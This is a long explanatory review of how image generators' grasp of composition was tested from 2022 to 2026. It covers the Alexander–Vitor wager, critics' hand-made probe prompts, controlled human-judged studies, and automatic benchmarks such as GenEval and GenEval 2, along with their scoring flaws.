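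By then the prompts had been public for three years, and readers asked whether OpenAI might have trained on them. Such training, which researchers call contamination, would make the result weaker evidence of a general skill. Alexander doubted that his bet was important enough for anyone to bother, and said the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty. When a reader suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, he posted a picture that the reader found convincing. A few close variants are some evidence, though weak, that the model had not simply memorised five scenes.

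Alexander also found a limit to this ability. He asked 4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a given headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key. The result was not quite right. He described the raven as perched nearly an arm's length from the fox's neck. He compared this to trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, but admitted he could not prove the comparison was apt.

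| Date | Model | Judge | Pictures judged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | Ten per prompt | 0/5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | Ten per prompt, with robots for people | 3/5 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| September 2022 | PARTI | Alexander | Ten per prompt | 2/5 |
| September 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Alexander | Ten per prompt | 0/5 |
| Later in 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI, ten raters | Apparently the four per prompt that Alexander published | 1/5 (cat) |
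| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen, with five raters | Ten per prompt | 2/5 (cat, farmer) |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | Chen, with five raters | Ten per prompt | 0/5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong contributor | Up to four per prompt | 4/5 (all but the raven) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, in his 2025 review | Pictures from December | 3/5 (cat, llama, farmer) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | The first for each prompt | 5/5 |

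### What the outside raters added

In 2022 Alexander scored the pictures himself, though he had written the prompts and wanted to win. That could explain why he made an allowance and counted a robot with a little hat as a farmer. Surge's raters had no money on the bet, and there were ten of them, so one person's eagerness or fussiness mattered less. Their verdict differed most from his on the farmer.

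The 20 judges who compared Imagen with DALL-E did not know which model was which, but the ten who judged accuracy could see the prompt. A viewer who has just read "a bell on its tail" will look for a bell near the tail and may see one in a vague round shape. Surge's writer admitted missing that the fox was standing on the astronaut's hand, which is easy to overlook for anyone who expects the astronaut to be holding it.

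Hiding the prompt removes this problem, but people who describe a picture freely leave things out. One of the two people who described DALL-E 3's lipsticked fox did not mention the lipstick. If a picture passed only when strangers named everything in the prompt, many correct pictures would fail, possibly including the cat that nine raters accepted in 2022. Asking neutral questions about each detail, such as what was on the llama's tail, would have been better, as would mixing in some pictures drawn by people to see how often raters rejected a correct one.

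Surge also had a business interest, which it stated openly. It sells human evaluation of AI models, and an article in which careful raters overturn a well-known blogger's verdict is good advertising for that service, so the company had a reason to look rigorous and perhaps to be strict. But Chen described Surge's work as training and measuring new language models, so it had little to gain from making developers look bad. He also ruled twice against models that he expected to succeed soon. A more concrete problem is that in 2024 he published neither the individual votes nor a rule for turning five ratings into a pass, so outsiders could not check how close the decisions were.

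The final round had the simplest judging. Gwern judged alone, and he knew whose pictures he was looking at and what was at stake. His own view in 2022 had been closer to Alexander's than to Vitor's. But both bettors had accepted him as judge, and the pictures were good enough that the judging method mattered less than it had in 2022 or 2024.

### Vitor's response

Vitor conceded in July 2025, in a comment under Alexander's announcement. He did not dispute any of the pictures, but he complained that Alexander had published a premature claim of victory in 2022 without asking him. He had seen hundreds of comments treating the bet as settled, and found it hard to push back against someone with so many more readers.

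Vitor also denied Alexander's claim that they had agreed to use robots, writing that Alexander "just did" it. If Vitor was right, the 2022 Imagen test did not follow the terms. This does not affect the final result, because GPT-4o drew people. Vitor also said that Alexander had apologised to several famous people but never to him, though the archived retraction contains a brief apology to him by name.

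Vitor thought he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot", and that the example prompts had been a bit too easy. He still considered composition one of the main struggles of current AI systems and thought they were very far from truly solving it. He also said he would have won a bet with a two-year limit. The available results support this, although nobody tested the best models in June 2024. DALL-E 3 had fallen one prompt short that January, and the first report of a pass came in September.

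## Hand-made test prompts from the sceptics, 2022 to 2026

Vitor complained that the wager's prompts were a bit too easy. Other sceptics had been writing harder ones since April 2022. A probe prompt is one that a critic writes to expose a particular weakness, usually tries only a few times, and judges personally. It is an easy way to test for a suspected fault directly, but a critic who is looking for failures will find more of them than an ordinary user would. Unless he also reports his successes, readers can't work out how often the model fails.

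### Fourteen prompts for DALL-E 2

Marcus and colleagues reported all their results. They wrote 14 prompts aimed at what they guessed were DALL-E 2's weak points and generated ten images for each. Five prompts produced at least one image that fully satisfied the request, but no prompt produced ten.

DALL-E 2 had the most trouble with relations between things. One prompt described a donkey holding one end of a rope in its mouth, an octopus holding the other end, and a cat jumping over the rope. Every picture had a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none showed more than one of the relations correctly. No picture correctly showed a red ball on a blue pyramid behind a car above a toaster. DALL-E 2 did better with a couple in evening wear caught in the rain without umbrellas, which six of the ten pictures showed correctly.

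The total of five depends on generous judging. The comments on individual prompts describe only three clear successes: the couple in the rain, an elephant behind a tree, and a red basketball with flowers on it in front of a similar blue one. The other two must come from doubtful cases, such as the seven pear pieces that could not have belonged to one pear, or turkeys behind what might have been a window screen instead of a screen door.

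Even so, DALL-E 2 did much better here than on Alexander's five prompts, all of which it failed that June. Five prompts drawn at random from the 14 would include at least three of its five successes about 20% of the time, enough to win a bet on Alexander's terms. The result of such a bet can therefore depend as much on the choice of prompts as on the choice of model.

The three authors gave two figures because different uses call for different standards. An illustrator who picks from a batch cares only about the best image in ten or even a hundred, so the relevant score is five out of 14. For a system that people must trust where safety is at stake, the authors wanted a much higher standard, by which the score was zero.

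### A horse riding an astronaut

The best-known test prompt asked for a horse riding an astronaut, the reverse of the picture that had made DALL-E 2 famous. Google's Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse well, but failed at the reverse in all four published attempts. In *Horse rides astronaut*, Marcus (2022) compared this to the old newspaper joke that "man bites dog" is news because it is so rare.

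Several researchers defended the model. Joscha Bach joked that it might have had the wrong training set, Luca Ambrogioni suggested that it had enough common sense to reject the request, and Gaspar Begus wondered whether it had learned which arrangements of things are usual. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got Imagen to draw the horse on top by rewording the request. Marcus inferred that the original failure could have "only one explanation", namely that the system did not understand the plain sentence. He added that its success with the astronaut on the horse might then have come from something closer to keyword matching than to grammar.

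The rewording does prove that Imagen was capable of drawing the scene. It does not dispose of Begus's suggestion, because a model can take some account of who is riding whom and still be overruled by what it usually sees. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds of the horse on top, given the prompt = odds before reading the prompt × L,

where L is how strongly the wording favours the horse on top. Suppose that horses on astronauts are 1,000 times rarer than the reverse in what the model has learned, and that the plain wording favours them by 50 to 1. The resulting odds are 1 to 20, and four attempts will all fail 82% of the time. If a more explicit wording favours the horse on top by 10,000 to 1, the odds become 10 to 1 and most attempts succeed. These numbers are invented, but they show that Marcus's explanation was not the only one available.

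His conclusion is partly right. Someone who understood the sentence would draw the horse on top however rare the scene was, so a weak response to word order is still a fault in how the model links language to images, though a smaller one than not understanding the sentence at all.

Prompts for objects with no usual arrangement are a better test, because the model can't fail them by defaulting to a familiar arrangement. Marcus also had an example of this kind, from the DeWeese lab at Berkeley, which had asked a member of the Imagen team for an image of a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. Imagen left out the grey cube and put the red cone on a blue cube. This supports Marcus's argument better than the horse prompt does, though it was a single request. Marcus had no access to Imagen, and he described his analysis as reading "tea leaves" rather than a proper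 experiment.

The prompt remained difficult for years. After Google released Gemini Ultra, Marcus tried again on DALL-E 3 to get a horse riding an astronaut, adding a bowl of cherries to avoid repeating the published wording. His one attempt failed. Gemini drew a horse riding an astronaut after a long series of corrections.

By then it was harder to attribute failures to language understanding alone. Marcus and Davis (2024) tested ChatGPT, which at the time passed image requests to DALL-E 3. When they asked for a violin with no bridge, the small piece of wood that holds up the strings, ChatGPT kept returning a violin with one. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024) notes that ChatGPT's written replies correctly stated that the strings would lie flat against the body. The language model had interpreted the request correctly,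 but the information was lost before it reached the image.

### Ernest Davis's rerun

The violin belonged to a set of 17 prompts, mostly about altered parts of animals and objects, that Davis and Marcus first tried in autumn 2022. Davis reran the set in November 2024 and again in July 2025. He gave ChatGPT three tries at each picture and told it what was wrong after each failure. A model that can use such criticism ought to improve with each try, whereas the ten images allowed in Alexander's bet were independent.

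Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, counted 11 failures in November 2024 and four in July 2025. ChatGPT now got ten of the 17 prompts right on the first try, including a rabbit with four ears, a white bicycle with green wheels and the violin without its bridge.

The earlier count is uncertain. Marcus and Davis had reported 13 failures from the same run, and Davis's comments on the individual pictures suggest 12. The improvement is large on any of these figures. Davis also repeated every prompt, including those that had passed, so his retest avoids the flaw he had found in Alexander's retest of GPT-3. By his own count, seven results changed, all for the better. If improvement and decline had been equally likely, the chance of that would be 1 in 128.

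The four remaining failures were also milder than the word suggests:

- An aeroplane with eagle's wings kept its ordinary wings as well. This was a plain failure to follow the prompt.
- A bicycle with no wheels had a front wheel at first. After correction, Davis's remaining complaint was about the chain.
- A bicycle with orange pedals failed because only one of the pedals was visible.
- A coffee cup with many holes was full of coffee that ought to have been pouring out. Davis had pointed out in 2024 that an empty cup would have avoided the problem, and the prompt never asked for a full one.

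So three of the four had more to do with how objects work than with how the prompt was worded. Davis also tried one new prompt, asking for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned, and ChatGPT failed it three times. But he chose it because of the trouble with the orange pedals, so it is not a fair sample of new prompts.

### Marcus's tests in 2025

In June 2025, Marcus returned to his own prompts in *Image generation*. He reported that Imagen 4, Google's newest model, was far better at lettering but still failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. It came close on the DeWeese lab's coloured blocks but didn't get them right. He also asked for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch on her right, with the time at twenty past three. Imagen 4 put the watch on her left hand and showed the wrong time. According to Marcus, image models were dreadful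 at showing any time except 10:10, the usual setting in watch advertisements.

OpenAI's tools did better on some of the 2022 prompts but not on the watch. Marcus also asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, choosing new words in case OpenAI had trained on the horse prompt. The picture showed the tree growing out of the monkey. ChatGPT's written reply identified the mistake, but ChatGPT could not correct the picture.

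In July, after Alexander announced that GPT-4o had passed all five of the wager's prompts, Marcus gave the same model a longer prompt. He wanted a stage with five figures in a fixed order. A person with only one arm was to stand at the far left, followed by a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child with a donkey in its arms and, at the far right, a doctor carrying a wheelless bicycle. The first picture gave the person two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel. Three more attempts produced similar errors.

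This prompt was much harder than any in the wager. Apart from including the right characters and objects, a model had to satisfy at least seven conditions: the arm, the legs, the heads, the two things carried, the missing wheels and the order. If it met each condition 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole scene right in 21% of pictures and would fail four times in a row 39% of the time. The same model would succeed 64% of the time on a prompt with two such conditions. Four failures are therefore compatible with a model that follows most instructions. The similarity of the errors is stronger evidence against GPT-4o, because it suggests a persistent difficulty with unusual numbers of parts.

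Alexander's own crowded picture of a fox, with a raven perched too far from its neck, had shown a similar limit. Alexander thought the solution would be an AI that could draw part of the picture, check the prompt and then continue. There is a little evidence for this from one of his readers, who used Gemini to correct the raven in two steps, first adding a bird on the other shoulder and then removing the old one. But the reader did the checking and planning, which Alexander expected the AI to learn.

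### Mastery or memorised examples?

Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2. But Alexander's post opened by saying the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality", and Marcus objected that success on some compositional prompts does not establish mastery in general. He also suspected contamination, pointing out that GPT-4o succeeded on prompts that people had already discussed and did less well on new ones.

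That last comparison is weak, because Marcus's new prompts were also harder. Even a model with no memorised examples would do worse on five deformed characters than on a farmer with a basketball. Marcus also supplied a new prompt about as hard as those in the wager, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and GPT-4o drew it correctly.

Publishing the prompts also helped the models less than the contamination argument would suggest. Imagen 4 failed to draw the horse and the astronaut three years after the prompt had appeared in one of the best-known criticisms of image generators. In November 2024, ChatGPT failed most of Davis's and Marcus's prompts about altered parts, which had been public for two years. It passed most of them in July 2025, after OpenAI had replaced DALL-E 3 with a new image tool. OpenAI could have trained the new tool on such examples,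 but publication alone had evidently not been enough.

Memorising exact prompts is only the crudest form of contamination, and it is fairly easy to test for, because a model that had memorised the horse and the astronaut should fail when someone changes the nouns. A reader of Alexander's post tried this with ChatGPT's free version. It proposed a scene, asked whether he wanted it, and then drew a horse riding a cowboy. It also drew a stack of coloured blocks that differed from the DeWeese lab's in colours and shapes, but it still made many errors with the woman and her watch. In September 2025 Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), asked three models for a photograph of a cake eating a cat. ChatGPT and Gemini drew it correctly, while Midjourney drew the cat eating the cake.

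These results make it unlikely that the better models had merely memorised particular scenes, but they don't rule out training aimed at a whole type of request, such as role reversals. Marcus would call such training a patch, since it might not help with other requests, such as five-legged dogs. But if a model can reverse the roles of any two things a user names, it has learned at least one part of compositionality, however it was trained.

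Alexander's other reply, about moving goalposts, was that each time critics named something AI could not do without "real understanding", AI had gone on to do it with better pattern-matching. Some of the criticism did shift. In May 2022 Marcus focused mostly on role reversals and stacked blocks, and by July 2025 his leading example was about counting limbs and heads. But his newer complaints went back to 2022 and were not invented after he lost the old ones. The pear in seven pieces dates from April of that year, and the prompts about parts of objects from that autumn. Marcus's list of complaints was always longer than the wager's, and by 2025 some of them no longer applied to the better models.

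New prompts as hard as the published ones would show whether a model has a general skill or relies on having trained on the published examples. For each published prompt, a tester would write a new one with the same grammar, the same number of details and equally unlikely pairings, and keep it private until the test. A model with a general skill should do about equally well on both sets, while one that relies on the published examples should do worse on the private set. Testers could check that the two sets are equally hard by running both on a model older than any of the prompts.

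The test would need about 60 old prompts and 60 new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% success on the old prompts to 70% on the new ones, at the usual 5% significance level. Marcus and Alexander's readers tried a handful each. Davis's rerun was larger and more careful, but all 17 of its prompts were public, and he had only one new prompt to compare them with.

### Image models from late 2025 and 2026

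Critics have not repeated the 2022 prompts systematically on newer models. In late May 2026, Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* still listed his latest image rerun as July 2025. The later evidence consists mostly of single prompts.

Labelling was still a weakness in September 2025. Language Log described a test by Gary Smith in which GPT-5 drew a reasonable possum but put four of five labels on the wrong body parts, with "tail" pointing to a foot. GPT-5 did no better when the blog's author asked for a labelled cat and a labelled human hand. It did label an existing image acceptably when the author uploaded one, so in that one trial the difficulty was in placing labels on a picture it was generating.

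OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) reported that it had a "thinking" mode with built-in reasoning, which sounds like a step towards the planning that Alexander had hoped for. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of his fox prompt on it. However, Willison (2026) posted another user's picture from the new model, in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The prompt used the plain wording that had failed with Imagen in 2022, but added that the riders were balancing on top of each other. Willison did not give the number of attempts, so the picture shows that the model can draw the scene, but not how reliably.

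Other requests continued to fail. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked for a spider missing its left front leg. The model removed a leg, which no earlier model had done for him, but it was the wrong one, and his corrections led to a spider with five legs. He later added that a more skilled user had got the right spider after a few attempts. Much as with Imagen and the horse in 2022, the model could draw the scene for an expert but did not draw it for someone who simply asked.

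Marcus tested the new model on bicycles in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*. He found its labelled bicycle better than earlier ones but still wrong in places, with a large gear labelled as the rear brake. He then asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and the model put a saddle-shaped handlebar at the back and built the rear brake into the rack. He granted that the average person could not do the task either. These errors show gaps in mechanical knowledge more than a failure to understand the prompt, and spotting all of them takes some familiarity with bicycles.

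### An offer without a taker

In July 2025 Marcus ended his reply to Alexander by offering to bet that clear failures of compositionality would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He said he had found half a dozen in GPT-4o in less than an hour, "evident even to a teenager". Nobody seems to have accepted the bet. Marcus has a separate bet, running to the same date, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, on whether AI can perform at least eight of ten difficult tasks. Marcus staked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000.

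Alexander had little reason to take the new offer. He had already refused the similar bet about GPT-4, and he had just given the fox as an example of failure in his victory post.

The offer also lacked a stake, a judge and a definition of "easy". Marcus's account of his own search suggests defining "easy" by how much searching it takes to find failures. If each test takes three minutes, a critic can run 20 in an hour, and six failures would mean a failure rate of 30% on prompts of his choosing. If the model failed only 5% of the time, he would need about 120 prompts and six hours to find six failures. The bettors would also have to agree on a judge, since a teenager can count a spider's legs but might well accept the tandem image as correct.

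## Controlled studies and benchmarks of relations, binding and counting

From 2022 onwards, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists tested image generators on larger sets of prompts and scored the pictures by a stated method. Such studies can estimate how often a model fails, which a handful of prompts cannot. At first people judged the pictures, but this was slow and expensive, so other researchers built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that software can score. The software made mistakes, and these mattered more as the models improved.

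### Relations and grammar in DALL-E 2

Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, tested DALL-E 2 on 15 basic relations. Eight were between objects, such as "in", "under" and "tied to", and seven involved an agent, such as "kicking" and "helping". For each relation, they wrote five prompts, such as "a teacup under a cylinder", by drawing random pairs from a list of 12 objects and characters, with a few restrictions to keep the prompts sensible. They kept the first 18 pictures for each of the 75 prompts and showed these pictures in grids to 169 online participants, who clicked on every picture that matched its prompt.

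On average, 22% of participants said a picture matched its prompt. The figure was 17% for relations between objects and 28% for relations involving agents, and no relation scored significantly above 50%. The 28% may be too high. Conwell and Ullman suspected that someone who has just read "a robot helping a robot" can see help in almost any picture of two robots touching.

Agreement also varied widely within a single relation. It was 87% for "a child touching a bowl" but 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that the model had probably been trained on many images of spoons in cups and had not learned what "in" and "on" mean.

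This unevenness helps explain how DALL-E 2 could fail all five of the wager's prompts. If every picture had the same 22% chance of success, ten independent attempts per prompt would have produced at least one success on 92% of prompts.

Leivada, Murphy and Marcus (2022) tested DALL-E 2 on eight grammatical phenomena, including passives, word order, negation, comparatives and sentences that leave out a repeated verb. They ran the tests in August and October 2022 and presented the first set of pictures for each prompt, without selecting the best or worst. Some of the failures were striking:

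- When they asked for a man drinking water and a woman drinking orange juice, every picture showed two people drinking orange juice.
- "The dog is chasing the man" and "the man is chasing the dog" produced similar pictures, in which it was often unclear who was chasing whom.
- "The woman broke the vase" worked fairly well, but most pictures for "the vase was broken by the woman" showed little more than a vase.
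- A woman without a handbag appeared with one.

The orange juice example is a failure of binding, because the prompt named both drinks but the picture showed only one. The vase example is stranger, because the two sentences mean the same thing.

The study is more useful as a catalogue of errors than as a measurement. Leivada and colleagues did not recruit outside judges, and said they were more interested in the types of error than in how often each occurred. They wrote that DALL-E 2 generally performed "at or near chance", but a drawing task has no obvious chance level, unlike a choice between two captions. They also used ambiguous sentences such as "The boy saw the girl using a magnifying glass", and noted that no picture showed the boy using it. Three pictures showed the girl using it, which is also a valid reading of the sentence.

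### Matching captions to pictures

Marcus had criticised Alexander for not using Winoground, a 2022 test of sensitivity to word order. Each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. "The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" would make such a pair. The model scores how well each caption fits each picture.

Each item has two pictures, A and B, and their correct captions, a and b. Under the strictest scoring, a model passes an item only if its numbers for both correct pairs, aA and bB, exceed those for both wrong pairs, aB and bA. Four random numbers can fall in 24 orders, and four of those put the correct pairs in the top two places, so a model that guesses will pass one item in six on average.

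Winoground tests models that score how well a caption matches a picture, such as CLIP. A generator like Imagen produces pictures but no such scores. Alexander could have used Winoground's captions as prompts, but he would still have needed someone to judge the pictures, which was the hard part of his own test. A model can also match captions to pictures correctly and still fail to draw what a caption describes, as ChatGPT's attempts at a violin without a bridge showed.

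Matching tests were relevant to DALL-E 2 because its text encoder came from CLIP. Marcus and colleagues noted in April 2022 that CLIP and similar models had not done significantly better than chance on one such test.

### DALL-E 3 on relations, counts and negation

Conwell and Ullman returned to the subject with Tawiah-Quashie after OpenAI released DALL-E 3. Their 2024 paper, *Relations, Negations, and Numbers*, used the same kind of picture grid, with 178 participants across its experiments. ChatGPT normally expands a prompt before passing it to DALL-E 3, so the researchers began each prompt with an instruction to leave the wording alone. Marcus cited the study as more systematic evidence than his own examples.

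On 35 prompts about physical relations, DALL-E 3's average agreement was 45%, compared with 17% for DALL-E 2 on similar prompts. DALL-E 3 did best with "in" and "near" and worst with "under" and "tied to". It also did better when the wording was more common in books, with a correlation of 0.43, which suggests that it still relied partly on familiar arrangements. But the measure of familiarity was rough. Only two of the prompts appeared in Google's collection of books, so the researchers had to average the frequencies of each prompt's two halves.

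*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports better results from a rerun of the 2022 experiment. DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 on every relation tested, and agreement exceeded 80% for some, including "on", "near" and "in". The 45% average is lower partly because it combines easy relations with hard ones. But "near" scored only 68% in the Harvard study, which used a different list of objects, so the choice of objects may matter too.

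DALL-E 3 was much worse at counting. Conwell and colleagues asked for one to six snails, potatoes or other common things, and agreement fell from about 75% for one to about 9% for six, with a sharp drop at four. They then requested up to 96 objects and used detection programs to count the results. DALL-E 3 tended to draw too many for any request up to about 48.

Negation was harder still. For prompts asking for "something that is not a snail", or one of five other things, agreement was 12% when ChatGPT was kept from rewording the prompt and 41% when it was free to reword it. The obvious solution is to replace "not a snail" with something else, such as a shoe, but ChatGPT did this in only about 13% of cases. In 71% it kept the snail in the prompt and suggested other things as well, and DALL-E 3 often drew all of them.

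The researchers also tried a system in which a language model first plans the layout, placing a labelled box for each object, and a version of Stable Diffusion then fills in the boxes. Agreement on the relation prompts was only 29%. The system did especially badly with "covering", at 14% against DALL-E 3's 54%, because a layout with a small potato box inside a large blanket box does not show that the blanket hides the potato.

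### How software scores a picture

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, introduced what became one of the most widely used automatic benchmarks. It has 553 prompts, all built from templates, for six tasks: drawing one object, drawing two objects, counting, colour, position, and attribute binding. One of the binding prompts is "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave". GenEval scores it as follows:

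1. The generator produces four pictures.
2. An object detector outlines everything it recognises in each picture and gives each object a confidence value. Objects below 0.3 do not count. If there is no bus or no microwave, the picture fails.
3. The software cuts out the bus and replaces everything around it with plain grey. It does the same with the microwave.
4. CLIP compares each cut-out with phrases such as "a photo of a green bus" and "a photo of a red bus", one for each possible colour, and picks the closest.
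5. The picture scores 1 if CLIP picks green for the bus and purple for the microwave, and 0 otherwise.

If three of the four pictures pass, the prompt scores 0.75. The binding score is the average over all 100 binding prompts, and the overall score is the average of the six task scores. For a position prompt, the software compares the centres of the two outlines and requires a minimum distance between them. For a counting prompt, it checks that the count is exact. It also raises the confidence threshold to 0.9 for these prompts, because the detector otherwise finds too many copies.

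CLIP is poor at binding, but cutting out the objects before using it to check binding largely avoids the problem, because CLIP then processes only one object at a time. Ghosh and colleagues measured agreement between the software and human annotators with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. On the binding task, kappa was 0.01 when CLIP was given the whole picture and 0.49 when it was given the cut-outs on a grey background. Between two human annotators, it was 0.65. Across all six tasks, GenEval's verdict matched the annotators' on 83% of pictures, and annotators agreed with each other on 88%.

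T2I-CompBench, another benchmark from 2023, covers more kinds of prompt. *Enhancing Alignment for Unified Multimodal Models via Semantically-Grounded Supervision* (2026) gives its size as 6,000 prompts. *Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes a later version that tests eight skills: binding of colours, shapes and textures, relations in two and three dimensions, non-spatial relations, counting, and complex combinations. Its scoring also relies on specialised models, some to detect objects and others to measure how well a text fits a picture.

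The wider coverage includes some prompts that do not describe a picture anyone could check. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that begins "The rich, complex flavors of the aged wine tantalized the palate". Scores can also depend on who or what marks the images. *Enhancing Alignment* replaces the original scoring with a general model that can answer questions about pictures, so its results are not comparable with older ones.

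GenEval's first results varied widely by skill. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, got 76% of the single-colour prompts right but scored 35% on counting, 6% on binding and 4% on position. The best model Ghosh and colleagues tested, DeepFloyd's IF-XL from 2023, scored 66% on counting and 35% on binding but only 13% on position. It also tended to put the first object named on the left, so it would get many "left of" prompts right without using the word "left".

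GenEval averages over every picture. Under the wager's best-of-ten rule, IF-XL's 13% on position would have become 75% if the attempts were independent.

### When the models outgrew the scorer

In 2025 Kamath and colleagues tested whether GenEval's automated scores still matched human judgement. They ran eight models on its prompts and had three people judge each picture, collecting about 23,000 judgements. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, GenEval's score of 44.8% was close to the human score of 42.5%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, GenEval's score was 75.4%, well below the human score of 93.1%. The human judges ranked Gemini first, but GenEval's scores placed it below Qwen-Image and Bagel.

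Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They attribute it to differences between newer models' pictures and the photographs GenEval's detector was trained on. In one case the detector mistook a correctly drawn toothbrush for a bird. In other cases a correct picture breaks the scoring rules. If the prompt asks for a suitcase under a table, for example, the outlines of the two objects overlap in a correct picture, so the software is likely to fail it.

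But arithmetic accounts for some of the drift. Let p be the true share of correct pictures, f the share of correct pictures that the software wrongly fails, and g the share of incorrect pictures that it wrongly passes. The reported score is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g.

Suppose both error rates stay at 20%. A model that is right 42.5% of the time then gets a reported score of 45.5%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A model that is right 93.1% of the time gets 75.9%, because it produces few incorrect pictures that the software could pass by mistake. These scores are close to GenEval's actual scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini. A scorer that never got worse could therefore have produced a gap of about this size, but not the wrong ranking. For Qwen-Image, this calculation gives 75.4%, while GenEval gave 81.4%, so the error rates must differ between models.

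*EPIC* (2026) reports similar errors. GenEval's software had marked 227 pictures made with a new method as incorrect, but GPT-5.5 rated 190 of them correct. Like Alexander's retest of GPT-3, the check covered only failures, so it could not find pictures that the software had wrongly passed. GPT-5.5 may also have wrongly accepted some of the 190.

GenEval was also saturated, which better scoring would not have fixed. By 2025, good generators could reliably draw a green bus and a purple microwave, and the best models were so close to the maximum score that the benchmark could no longer be used to rank them. When a language model first expanded the prompts, as many generators now do automatically, human judges gave all four of the newer models at least 94.8%, and Gemini 96.7%.

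### Which skills improved first

GenEval 2, the replacement that Kamath and colleagues proposed, has 800 prompts. They measure a prompt's difficulty by its number of "atoms", which are the objects, attributes, relations and counts it specifies. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. The benchmark has 100 prompts at each level from three to ten atoms. Counts go up to seven, compared with four in GenEval, and the relations include "behind", "chasing" and "jumping over".

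Annotators marked which atoms were correct in a sample of pictures, and the table shows the percentage correct for each skill. None of these figures comes from the developer of the model being tested. Most of the GenEval 2 team worked on it at Meta, which made none of the eight models.

| Model | Year | Objects | Attributes | Counting | Position | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 55 | 30 | 22 | 12 | 18 |
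| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 74 | 42 | 29 | 16 | 29 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 2024 | 87 | 66 | 50 | 41 | 47 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 92 | 70 | 52 | 40 | 56 |
| Flux.1-dev | 2024 | 88 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 44 |
| Bagel | 2025 | 93 | 76 | 56 | 51 | 58 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 99 | 86 | 70 | 60 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 99 | 91 | 70 | 70 | 87 |

Models improved at attributes earlier than at the other compositional skills. In 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 got about two-thirds of attributes right but most positions wrong. Attribute scores only partly measure binding, because a prompt with a single object gives the model no other object to attach an attribute to, but Kamath and colleagues found that many of the remaining errors came from attaching attributes to the wrong object. Position scores started lowest and rose substantially. By 2025, the best model was weakest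 at counting and position, and still got three in ten of each wrong.

Without expanded prompts, Gemini got 84% of atoms right but only 31% of complete prompts. Qwen-Image, with expanded prompts, did best on complete prompts, at 36%. Gemini's success rate on complete prompts fell from 58% with three atoms to 4% with ten.

That drop is steeper than it would be if the errors were independent. At 84% per atom, a model should then get 60% of three-atom prompts right, which is close to the actual figure, and 18% of ten-atom prompts, which is far above the actual 4%. In their survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025), Vatsa, Bharati and Singh argue that models do worse on combinations of negation, counting and spatial relations than their results on each skill would predict. GenEval 2 gives this some support, but its long prompts may also contain a larger share of counts and relations, which are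 harder than objects. The 4% is also rough, since it appears to rest on two successes in 50 pictures.

### The wager's prompts on the same scale

Leaving out the art style, the wager's farmer prompt has six atoms under GenEval 2's counting method: the farmer, the cathedral, the basketball, its colour, and the relations "in" and "holding". The fox prompt has seven. Stable Diffusion 2.1 got no prompt of six or more atoms right, which fits the failures Alexander recorded in 2022. Gemini got 36% of six-atom prompts and 18% of seven-atom ones right.

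With ten independent attempts at each prompt, even the lower of Gemini's rates would have given Alexander about a 98% chance of winning. The wager's outcome is therefore consistent with the low benchmark scores.

GPT-4o did better than these rates would suggest. A model that gets 36% of pictures right has about a 0.6% chance of getting all five scenes right at the first attempt. Either GPT-4o, which Kamath and colleagues did not test, was well ahead of Gemini, or the wager's scenes were easier than GenEval 2 prompts of the same length. The second explanation is at least partly right, because many GenEval 2 prompts ask for several copies of an object and none of the wager's did. A model could therefore have passed the wager without being able to draw six of the same object.

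### Newer tests and newer scorers

GenEval 2 tries to avoid its predecessor's scoring problems by asking a separate question about each atom. A model that can answer questions about pictures gives a probability that each atom is correct, and the picture's score is the geometric mean of those probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

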